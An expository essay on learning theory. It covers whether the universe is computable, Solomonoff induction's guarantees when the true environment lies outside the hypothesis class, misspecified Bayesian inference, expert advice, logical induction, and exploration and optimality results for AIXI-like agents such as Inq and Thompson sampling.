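Every finite record of observations is computable, because a program can contain the record and print it. Experiments produce only finite records, so they cannot rule out a computable universe. They also cannot prove that the universe is computable, because any finite record could be the beginning of an uncomputable sequence.

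The most persuasive evidence against computability would probably be a device that answered questions about which programs halt. But even if someone asked it about a million programs and never caught it in a mistake, there would still be a computable explanation. A hidden computer could store how many of the million programs halt, which takes only 20 bits. It could then run them all in parallel until that many had halted, and correctly report that the rest never will.

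This explanation requires the hidden computer to finish before the box replies, and some of the programs might run for longer than the age of the universe. Fast replies would therefore be strong evidence that the box used unknown physics, but they would not show whether that physics was uncomputable or just allowed very fast computation.

Tests of randomness have the same limitation. In 2010 Cristian Calude and colleagues compared long strings of bits from quantum devices with strings from computer programs, and presented the differences as experimental evidence that quantum randomness is incomputable. Such tests can show that the quantum strings differ from the output of those programs, but there are infinitely many other programs.

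Evidence that the universe is uncomputable would have to come through theory. Physicists would have good reason to believe it if observations strongly supported a set of equations, and a mathematician proved that those equations have uncomputable consequences under conditions that really occur. Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe violates even the super-bold thesis, but that calling the thesis true would be very premature. That seems fair, although anyone who accepts genuine quantum randomness has to read the thesis as a claim about probabilities.

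The length of the shortest program that fits the data may matter more to a learner than whether such a program exists, because a program that merely stores the data doesn't help predict what comes next. Whether the universe is computable is a separate question from how well a predictor whose hypotheses are all computable would do in an uncomputable universe.

### Starting from the prediction rule

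In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2018) takes the predictions of the Solomonoff-Levin mixture as the basic law and derives the appearance of a physical world from them. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which theorists suppose that a computable world exists and prove that the mixture learns to predict it. Müller now calls his approach algorithmic idealism.

*Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) states two postulates. The first is that an agent's "self state" contains everything there is to say about the agent at a given moment. This state is an abstract pattern of information that makes no reference to a surrounding world. The second is that universal induction gives the probability of moving from one self state to another. In the simplest version, which Müller calls the bit model, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, and universal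 induction gives the probability of each new bit.

Müller proves that a world with simple laws can emerge from this. Take any computable rule μ for generating bits, and let *K*(μ) be the length of its shortest program. With a probability of at least

$$2^{-K(\mu)}$$

the chances of what the agent sees next will converge to those given by μ. From then on, the agent's experience is almost exactly what it would be in a world that followed μ, and the agent can explain its experience by that world's history and laws. A rule whose program is ten bits shorter has a minimum probability about a thousand times higher, so Müller argues that agents should expect simple laws.

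The theorem gives each computable law a nonzero minimum probability of emerging, but these minimums need not add up to one. It therefore doesn't show that some simple law will almost certainly emerge. The predictions also depend on which universal machine defines the mixture, so Müller counts only those that hold for every such machine.

Müller designed the theory for puzzles that ordinary physics handles badly. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) imagines a dying patient who has paid for a computer simulation of their brain and wants to know whether they will wake up in it. Nobody else could check the answer, because the simulated person would say yes in either case. The theory gives a probability of waking up in the simulation, which depends on the patient's self state and the simulation's structure. It also implies that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed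 by chance from random motion in space, however many of them the universe contains.

Strings in the bit model only grow, so an agent never forgets anything. This is an obvious flaw, which Müller calls the erasure problem, and he has not yet proved his theorems for agents that forget. The theory also does not explain why physical laws take the form they do, and he has only preliminary results on why they should be quantum. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), whose current version corrects some overstatements in the original, treats the framework as an active research programme.

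A designer cannot use the theory to guarantee that the universe is in the computable class. To show that it agrees with ordinary physics, Müller assumes that physical processes generate percepts with computable probabilities, which is close to assuming the bold thesis. The theory does explain why the world appears to have simple probabilistic laws, and wild fluctuations in those laws would count against it. But people already knew about the simple laws, so they support the theory less than a successful new prediction would. Many of its new predictions concern private experiences, such as waking up in a simulation, that only the person involved could check.

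## How well does a predictor do if the universe is not in its set?

If the universe is uncomputable, a predictor that considers only computable hypotheses does not have the true one in its set. Its predictions may still be good, as Le Verrier's tables were for most purposes. Mathematicians have proved two limits on how bad its predictions can be, and only one of the proofs requires the set to contain the true hypothesis.

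### Two guarantees from one inequality

Suppose that actions have no effect, so the learner only has to predict a sequence of percepts. The Solomonoff-Levin mixture gives a sequence *x* the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

where ν runs through all the lower semicomputable environments. A common choice for the weight *w*(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. One can also build such a mixture by feeding coin tosses to a universal Turing machine as if they were a program. The probability of *x* is then the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that with computable weights the two constructions give the same family of predictors.

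Like any mixture, ξ(*x*) is at least *w*(ν)ν(*x*) for every environment ν and every sequence *x*, and both guarantees follow from this.

Suppose the true environment μ is in the class with weight *w*. The logarithm of μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*) can then never exceed −ln *w*. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. Averaged over the percepts that μ might produce, each term is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The relative entropy is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. If ξₜ(*a*) and μₜ(*a*) are the probabilities of percept *a* at step *t*, then

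$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(\xi_t(a) - \mu_t(a)\big)^2\Big] \le -\ln w$$

Under the convergence guarantee, the total error over an infinite future is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the same limit for a measure that compares the square roots of the probabilities.

The other guarantee makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of both sides of the inequality gives

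$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) - \log_2 w(\nu)$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss. On every sequence, it exceeds the loss of any member by at most −log₂ *w*(ν) bits. This guarantee is agnostic because it compares the mixture with the members of a reference set and holds whatever the true environment is.

If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to a program of about 125 characters, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most 693. With yes-or-no percepts, a prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the mixture makes at most about 35,000 predictions that bad over its whole future. If the environment is also deterministic and the mixture must guess the next bit, it makes at most 1000 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the probability the mixture gives to the record, and that probability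 can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

If the environment is a member of the mixture with weight 2^-1000, the mixture loses at most 1000 bits more than that member. That is at most a thousandth of a bit per step over a million steps, but the guarantee is no use over the first 1000 steps, because a predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 also loses only 1000 bits. The weight also depends on the choice of universal machine, and Sterkenburg points out that changing the machine can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor.

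The agnostic guarantee still holds if the universe is uncomputable, because its proof uses only the sequence that occurred and the member of the set that the predictor is compared with. The sequence could come from an uncomputable law, from an opponent or from no law at all. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction works in every possible world, but hoped to show that it works wherever any method does.

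The comparison is reassuring only if some member predicts well. It also limits only the total loss: Sterkenburg notes that, on some sequence, a member can eventually predict every next bit correctly even though the mixture does not. The comparison covers only the percepts that followed the agent's actual actions, which is one reason these guarantees do not carry over to choosing actions.

### A predictable sequence that no program can produce

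If we number all programs, we can define a halting record whose *k*th bit is 1 if program *k* halts and 0 if it runs for ever. No program can produce the whole record, but a short program can produce its first *n* bits by the same method that the hidden computer could use to imitate a halting device. It stores how many of the first *n* programs halt, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and runs them in parallel until that many have halted. The rest never halt, so their bits are 0. Mathematicians call this result Barzdins' lemma, after Jānis Bārzdiņš.

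If everything in the program except the count takes 500 bits, the mixture's total loss on the first million bits is at most about 520 bits, compared with a million for a predictor that gives each bit a probability of one half. Doubling the number of programs adds about one bit to this bound, so the average loss per bit falls towards zero. The mixture predicts the halting record almost perfectly even though the record is outside the class, because for every length the class contains a short program that correctly outputs the record up to that length.

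A real computer could not achieve this by trying every possible count, because a count that was too high would make it wait for ever for one more program to halt. A program stuck waiting like this produces no further output and so adds nothing to the mixture, but no computer can tell in general which programs will get stuck.

Chaitin's Omega encodes the same information as compactly as possible. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program comes from coin tosses, on a machine where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of length *L* that halts therefore contributes 2^(−L) to Omega. Omega's first 20 bits are enough to work out which programs of up to 20 bits halt. One runs all programs in parallel and adds up the contributions of those that halt, until the total reaches the number given by the 20 bits. No other program of up to 20 bits can halt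 after that, because its contribution would push the total past Omega.

Gregory Chaitin proved that no program shorter than *n* − *c* bits can output the first *n* bits of Omega, where *c* is a constant. Neither the mixture nor any computable predictor does better on Omega than a fair coin by more than a constant.

### Can a person beat the mixture?

In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) asked how an AI should deal with uncertainty if it cannot have a universal prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior was meant to beat any computable probability distribution that someone might put over the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. If people reason about an uncomputable universe in computable steps, their reasoning is already included in Solomonoff's mixture of distributions.

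A comment about *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* states precisely that a computable human cannot beat the mixture's total log score by more than a constant, even if the universe is uncomputable "and loves the human". This is correct, since it restates the agnostic guarantee. The mixture does very well on the halting record, while both the mixture and the human fail on Omega.

*Does Solomonoff always win*, a post on LessWrong, tests the claim in three games. A person and a Solomonoff predictor see the same sequence of bits, which may be uncomputable:

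| Game | What counts | How far ahead the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | The logarithm of the probability given to each bit | A constant amount |
| Betting | Money staked at even odds, with no debts allowed | A constant factor |
| Forced guess | One dollar won or lost on each guess | Without limit |

In the forced-guess game, each bit is the opposite of the mixture's guess, so the mixture has lost 1000 dollars after 1000 guesses. The winnings of a player who always says 0 and a player who always says 1 add up to zero, so at least one of them has no net loss.

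Like any predictor on a sequence built against it, the mixture loses at least one bit per step. But it can lose only a constant amount more than a fair-coin predictor would, so its probabilities must approach one half, which reflects how little it can predict about the sequence. A commenter called the game unfair because it turns tiny departures from one half into whole dollars. Another replied that real life can also force a choice. That is true, so a low log loss is not enough for every purpose, but the player can avoid most of the damage by choosing at random.

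### A box that solves the halting problem

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens tell us our universe has uncomputable laws and offer to sell us boxes that solve the halting problem, each answering one query an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People want to buy the boxes, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI's prior covers only computable worlds, so it declares that such boxes have zero probability and that the sample has been right by chance.

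Dai concludes that this prior does not capture what people mean by induction, since people would eventually believe the aliens. He is right that the prior gives zero probability to a box that is correct about every program. But it does not follow that the AI would attribute the box's answers to pure chance. If the scientists ask about the programs in numerical order, the answers are the halting record, and the mixture soon predicts them well. After a million queries, which would take 114 years, the mixture has lost only about 520 bits, whereas the hypothesis of pure chance has lost a million.

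The scientists could also use the box to find Omega, one bit per query. They would first ask about a program that adds up the contributions of all halting programs and stops if the total passes one half. Depending on the answer, they would then ask about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. The mixture gives each answer a probability of about one half, but so would any scientist who had to predict it by computation.

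In the discussion of the three games, Dai suggested that a person with a halting box could compute Omega exactly and so beat the mixture. He doubted that this settled the matter, since an AI might do better if the box were part of its environment. His doubt was justified. If only the person can use the box, the person is not a computable predictor and the guarantee does not apply. If the mixture also receives the box's answers, the person's method of turning those answers into predictions is a program, and the mixture will match it up to a constant.

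A participant in *Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, another LessWrong discussion, replaced the box with a sheet of paper that the aliens claim shows the first thousand bits of Omega. People slowly check the bits one by one. The participant argued that the mixture would give each further bit only a 50 per cent chance of being correct, no matter how many earlier bits had proved correct.

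This is wrong if the mixture's past data include the sheet. One of the mixture's members treats the sheet as random and then predicts that each checked bit will match it. This member needs only a short program, and every match doubles its odds against a member that expects coin tosses. But few matches may be available. In 2002 Cristian Calude and colleagues computed 64 bits of Omega for one simple machine. If the matching rule starts with odds of 2⁶⁰ to one against it, it needs 60 matches to reach even odds, and by then people may have run out of bits they can check.

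The same participant asked whether people who trusted a correct sheet would still hold a more accurate belief than the mixture, even if they could not use it to win bets. Another replied that Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations, and a third pointed out that one of its programs could contain a theory of halting boxes. But the guarantee does not cover beliefs about the 900th bit if nobody will ever check that bit, so a learner can match everyone's predictions and still lack some of their knowledge.

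Testing such a box is difficult. Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, raised the possibility that aliens have a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dai (2005), in a reply under the same title, suggested asking the box whether a search for a proof or disproof that such a method exists would ever end. He also suggested choosing a solution first and building a hard problem around it, but an ordinary computer using the aliens' method would pass that second test too.

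Giving the AI a stronger prior still leaves some possible universes out. Dai once proposed weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory, but that prior gives zero probability to a device that decides every statement of set theory. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* therefore asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's method might be "good enough" in practice, even without correct beliefs. The agnostic guarantee shows that the exact mixture is good enough when judged by total log loss against computable rivals.

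### The closest wrong hypothesis

Most practical learners use a far smaller class than Solomonoff's, so their class can omit the true environment even if the world is computable. Bayes' rule still concentrates belief on the member with the lowest average log loss if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the class is finite, and no other member ties for the lowest loss.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 50 per cent or that it is 80 per cent. On average, the 80 per cent hypothesis loses about 0.12 bits more per toss than the 50 per cent one. After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50 per cent are typically about 4,700 to 1, so the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis, though it is the better of the two.

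If two environments in the set are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on either. Demski and Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* that when realizability fails, a learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and it can misjudge averages and causes.

For example, take a fair coin and a learner that considers only one third and two thirds as the probability of heads, with equal priors. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them, so after any number of tosses the odds are

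$$2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

After 10,000 tosses, one side of the coin is typically ahead by about 100, so the learner gives one hypothesis odds of 10³⁰ to 1. But the lead will keep switching sides for ever. When the learner is nearly certain, it predicts a 67 per cent chance of a result that occurs only half the time. The agnostic guarantee still holds, because the learner never loses more than one bit in total beyond the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses lose about 1.085 bits per toss on average, while predicting 50 per cent every time would lose only 1.

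A predictor with a narrow class can do even worse on data that follow a pattern. Laplace's rule averages over coins with every possible bias. Suppose the tosses come in runs that double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After a long run of heads, about two thirds of all tosses have been heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. The next run is tails and is twice as long. The rule gives tails the higher probability only after a third of that run, and by the end its probability for heads has fallen to one third.

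After 20 runs, or about a million tosses, a learner that predicts the more likely side has made about 350,000 mistakes, while one that repeats the previous toss has made about 20. Laplace's rule has no closest bias to converge to, because the fraction of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever. Its average log loss at the end of each run is about 0.92 bits per toss, barely better than the 1 bit from assuming a fair coin.

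A large class can make a predictor do badly even when the data are independent and one member is clearly the best. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). Their learner predicted a number *Y* from another number *X*, using polynomial curves of degree up to 50. The options included the best curve, the flat line *Y* = 0. The models were misspecified because they assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, while about half of the 100 data points were exactly at (0, 0), with no noise.

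Although these easy points lie on the correct line, standard Bayesian averaging produced a curve that wiggled far from the line and predicted poorly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments on linear models, the learner put its weight on more and more complicated models as the sample grew. When they removed the easy points, standard Bayesian averaging predicted well.

The agnostic guarantee still holds here. Many wiggly curves pass near (0, 0) and spread out elsewhere, so their average gives narrow predictions at the easy points and wide ones at the others. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single member can represent, and so achieves a low log loss. However, the goal was to find the right curve, and the average only describes the noise well.

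Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner respond more slowly to data. They raise each probability in Bayes' rule to a power η between 0 and 1:

$$w(\nu \mid x) \propto w(\nu)\,\nu(x)^{\eta}$$

With η at one half, two observations count as much as one normally would. The SafeBayes method chooses η by testing how well different values would have predicted each new observation. On the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and recovered a curve close to the correct one. The method can be used without knowing in advance how the class is wrong, but it cannot find a good curve that the class lacks.

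### Learning from experts instead of hypotheses

One can also give up the idea that one of the candidates is true. In prediction with expert advice, the candidates are experts whose forecasts the learner can use, and the only thing that matters is how well they have done. At every step each expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies the expert's weight by

$$e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$$

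and then either averages the forecasts or follows an expert chosen at random according to the weights. With *N* experts, *n* steps and a suitable η, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \ln N}$$

With 1000 experts, this bound is about 186 over 10,000 steps, which is less than 2 per cent of the number of steps. Over a million steps, it is less than 0.2 per cent. The proof makes no assumption about the data. An opponent may choose each outcome after seeing the learner's weights, as long as the opponent cannot predict the learner's random choice. With log loss and η = 1, the method is exactly Bayes' rule, so the Solomonoff mixture also has an agnostic guarantee.

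Random choice largely solves the forced-guess game, in which the mixture always guessed the more likely bit and lost all 1000 times. Suppose one expert always guesses 0 and the other always guesses 1. Over 1000 guesses, the learner makes on average at most about 19 more mistakes than the better expert, so it finishes on average at most about 37 dollars behind.

The method needs good experts. If the only experts were coins with fixed biases, the learner would do badly on the doubling runs. If it also had an expert that repeated the previous toss, it would soon follow that one. So the designer still has to choose a set, but it has to contain a useful prediction method rather than a correct description of the world. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to defend induction. He argues that it's reasonable to rely on methods with a good record even if we cannot show that nature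 is regular.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar idea to mathematical uncertainty. A reasoner may know all the axioms of arithmetic and still not know the millionth digit of π, so it needs probabilities for statements it has not had time to check. Aaronson mentions the paper in *Stuff That's Happened* as an attempt to answer a question his blog's readers had often raised.

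Logical induction treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The traders are programs that run within a reasonable time, and Garrabrant and colleagues require that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day the algorithm admits one more trader and sets prices at which the traders as a group can make almost no profit.

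A trader's purchases must change gradually with the price, so a sudden rule such as "buy if the price is below one half" is not allowed. Suitable prices therefore always exist, and a program can find them, so logical induction is computable, unlike the Solomonoff mixture. It avoids Putnam's diagonal argument because its guarantee is weaker, covering only exploitation by traders that run much faster than the algorithm does.

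A trader can profit from wrong prices without understanding the whole world. Suppose the market price of heads on tosses of a fair coin swung between one third and two thirds, like the belief of the learner with two wrong hypotheses. A trader that bought heads at one third and sold at two thirds would earn about 17 cents per share on average. The algorithm's prices cannot leave such a profit available for ever, so they cannot stay miscalibrated in this way, provided the market learns the results soon enough.

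If a program never halts, the method's probabilities may never show this, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the method eventually assigns a low probability to the program halting within any period that can be computed. The main weakness is that the algorithm is extremely slow, and the theorems generally set no useful limit on how long it takes to learn a pattern.

### Can an approximation keep the guarantees?

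A designer might prefer to run a computable approximation to the Solomonoff mixture. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this forces a choice between two of the usual defences of Solomonoff's method.

Critics say the prior is arbitrary because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice matters less as more data arrive. Each such mixture gives any sequence of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other mixture gives it, so the predictions of any two almost surely come to agree. Critics also say the mixture is useless because nobody can compute it. Defenders reply that a computer can approximate it.

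Neth argues that the approximations need not agree in the long run. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. In a simpler case, one learner gives equal priors to a fair coin and to a source that produces only zeros, while another considers only the fair coin. If the data are all zeros, the first learner becomes almost certain that the zeros will continue forever, while the second still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, so their predictions move further apart as data accumulate. Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two priors ending in maximal disagreement.

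One could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but then all of them would rule out some computable worlds before seeing any data. A defender could also say that the true prior is the uncomputable one, and that the approximations are tools for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that it can neither compute nor act on. His doubt seems reasonable for a machine, because its behaviour comes entirely from the program it runs.

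Despite the dilemma, the agnostic guarantee still holds for a computable mixture of a smaller set. The mixture loses at most a constant amount more than any predictor it includes. But a designer has to choose which predictors to include, and two designers who choose differently may build machines that never agree.

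## What does a broader set cost an agent that must act?

A predictor loses little by using a very broad set of environments, and its wrong predictions don't change what happens next. An agent that must act is worse off because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never learn what other actions would have led to. It can also make mistakes that it can never undo.

AIXI is the Bayesian agent that plans with a universal mixture. According to Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour with a small total error, much as the Solomonoff-Levin mixture does for sequences, but it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Similarly, someone who has lunch at the same café every day can learn to predict its food and still not know whether the café next door is better.

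### Two doors that lock

Suppose an agent faces two doors, and whichever one it goes through locks behind it. The agent's class contains just two environments. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

If the agent goes left with probability *p*, its expected reward per step is *p* in one environment and 1 − *p* in the other. The smaller of the two is at most one half, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always goes left gets no reward in the second environment. The agent learns which environment it is in from its first reward and predicts every percept perfectly from then on, but by then the door has locked and it cannot change its choice.

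If the doors did not lock, an agent that chose wrongly could go back and lose very little. Much of reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that this assumption removes all real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. They think it may have misled researchers about how agents should explore dangerous environments.

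Theorists often measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have collected from the start. An agent behind the wrong door has a regret of a million after a million steps. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) notes that traps make it impossible to limit regret in general environments.

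If the designer knows that the left door is safe, the class can exclude the environment where it isn't, and the agent will go left. Otherwise the class has to include both environments, and no policy does well in both. The class of all computable environments contains such a pair for every choice the agent could face.

### What can an agent still promise?

AIXI compares policies by their value, the expected reward from the present step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If γₖ is the weight of the reward *r*ₖ at step *k*, the value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history *h* is

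$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by Γₜ keeps the value in the same range. The most common choice is geometric discounting, in which each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.99, the next 69 steps have half the total weight.

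Because traps rule out any guarantee about an agent's whole life, Lattimore and Hutter ask only how well it does in the long run. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

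Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent that has gone through the wrong door therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it could do now would earn more. These are very weak requirements, yet many agents fail to meet them.

### Why optimality is hard to reach

Lattimore and Hutter considered the class of all deterministic computable environments. They also assumed deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. Their main negative result has three parts.

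If a program can compute the discount weights, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Take an environment with two actions, in which "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal policy's value would eventually have to stay close to 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 "downs" covers a quarter of the weight of the agent's future, which cuts the value at the start of the run to 3/8 or less. So after some step *T*, the policy would never play "down" 29 times in a row.

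Another environment is identical until step *T*. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down gives 0 until the 29th down in a row, which gives 1, as does every later down. The policy never plays down 29 times in a row, so it receives the same percepts as before and its value never exceeds 1/2. A policy that kept playing down would have a value of about 3/4. The gap never closes, although the policy was supposed to be optimal in every environment in the class.

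The result also shows that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discounting. The proof adapts Putnam's diagonal argument to a game with two actions. The environment runs the policy's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The policy gets no reward at any step, although an agent that always did the opposite would get 1 every time.

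An environment like this is about as complex as the policy it defeats. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally so hostile, but they note that if the environment is itself a learning agent, each side might keep growing more complex to outwit the other.

The last part concerns agents that become more far-sighted as they age. If the weight of step *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), an agent at step *t* gives half of its remaining weight to rewards from step 2*t* onwards. To discover slow rewards, it would repeatedly have to explore for *t* steps in a row, starting at step *t*. This would use too large a share of its steps, so no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights.

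With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter did find a weakly optimal policy. It lists the environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step *n*, it starts a burst of about log *n* random actions with probability 1/*n*. The bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any reward that matters to the agent, but they take up a shrinking share of its time. The policy is uncomputable because no program can reliably find the first environment that fits.

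### How AIXI stops looking

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments has this property. AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a much smaller class. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its giving one from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later values of *i*. The discount factor is 0.9.

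At the start, trying the risky action once is worthwhile because the agent can keep using it if it yields a reward. This plan has a value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But if the agent tries the risky action again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never yield a reward is then 102/103, or about 99 per cent. One more attempt has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent returns to the safe action.

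It will then take the safe action forever, because that action gives the same reward in every environment in the class and so provides no new information. If the risky action in fact starts giving reward at step 150, the agent gets half the reward it could and never finds out, even though its class includes the true environment with a positive weight. Realizability guarantees that the agent predicts the results of its own actions well, but not that it will ever try the better action.

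Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable, given the dangers of exploration. In this example the agent does act optimally under its prior, since it expects to lose more than it would gain from another attempt. But whether it stops too early depends on the prior its designer happened to choose.

### Agents that keep exploring

An older method, Thompson sampling, explores more. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. In the example, after the failure at step 100, each later draw has a chance approaching 1 in 103 of picking an environment in which the risky action already succeeds, so the agent will eventually try it again.

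The agent's belief in the true environment generally never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment and learns the best policy. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Leike also proved that its regret grows more slowly than time if the environment always allows the agent to recover from mistakes, an assumption that excludes the locked doors.

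*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) went further with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length. An expedition is the plan for a given number of steps that Inq expects to change its beliefs the most. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. When it isn't following an expedition, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

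Inq never commits to a whole expedition, because having to finish long ones would repeatedly lower its value. For a three-step expedition, the chance of choosing each step is at most 1/36, so the chance of completing all three is at most about 1 in 47,000. But Inq has unlimited time. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its chance of exploring shrinks to zero. This can happen only if no expedition would give it much more information. Its beliefs about every course of action within its horizon are then nearly correct, so it can choose the best one.

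Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter had still listed this as impossible in 2015, citing Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. The two theorems are consistent because each part of the negative one has a condition that Inq does not meet:

| What the negative theorem rules out | Why it does not apply to Inq |
|---|---|
| Strong optimality for a deterministic policy, if the discounting is computable | Inq decides at random when to explore |
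| Weak optimality for a computable policy | Inq is uncomputable |
| Weak optimality when step *k* has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | The proof for Inq requires a horizon that does not keep growing |

In the first row, the policy's randomness matters rather than the discounting, because geometric discounting is computable and both theorems cover it. A deterministic policy that is about to play "down" 29 times in a row has a low value at that moment, because the run is certain to follow. A random policy that starts the run with probability one in a million loses almost no expected value.

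An agent can keep exploring forever even if its chance of exploring at each step shrinks towards zero. If it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, its chance of not exploring between step 1000 and step one million is about one in a thousand, and this chance falls towards zero as the period gets longer. There is no step *T* after which the agent will certainly never explore, so no environment can be built around one.

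However, randomness does not help a computable policy. An environment can compute the policy's probabilities and reward the action the policy is less likely to take. This keeps the policy's average reward at about one half or less, when the best possible is 1. Cohen and colleagues also tentatively suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal.

A simplified Inq, which looked only six steps ahead, was tested in small grid worlds with one source of reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, another agent that explores for information. On a 20-by-20 grid, it beat Thompson sampling and did about as well as BayesExp. The grids had no traps, so the experiment doesn't show how Inq performs when exploration is dangerous.

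### Priors that fix an agent's behaviour

In prediction, changing the universal machine behind the prior adds at most a constant to the mixture's loss. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because a bad prior can stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. Inq and Thompson sampling explore enough to overcome a bad prior eventually.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. Then combine them:

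$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, with a positive weight on every computable environment. If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any deviation. It will follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

As long as the agent obeys, no evidence can change its mind. Each percept has the same probability under the environment ν as under the mixture ξ, so observing it doesn't change their relative weights. The AI in glomerulus's example could correct its belief about the colour of the sky by looking up, but an agent with a dogmatic prior would expect to lose everything if it looked.

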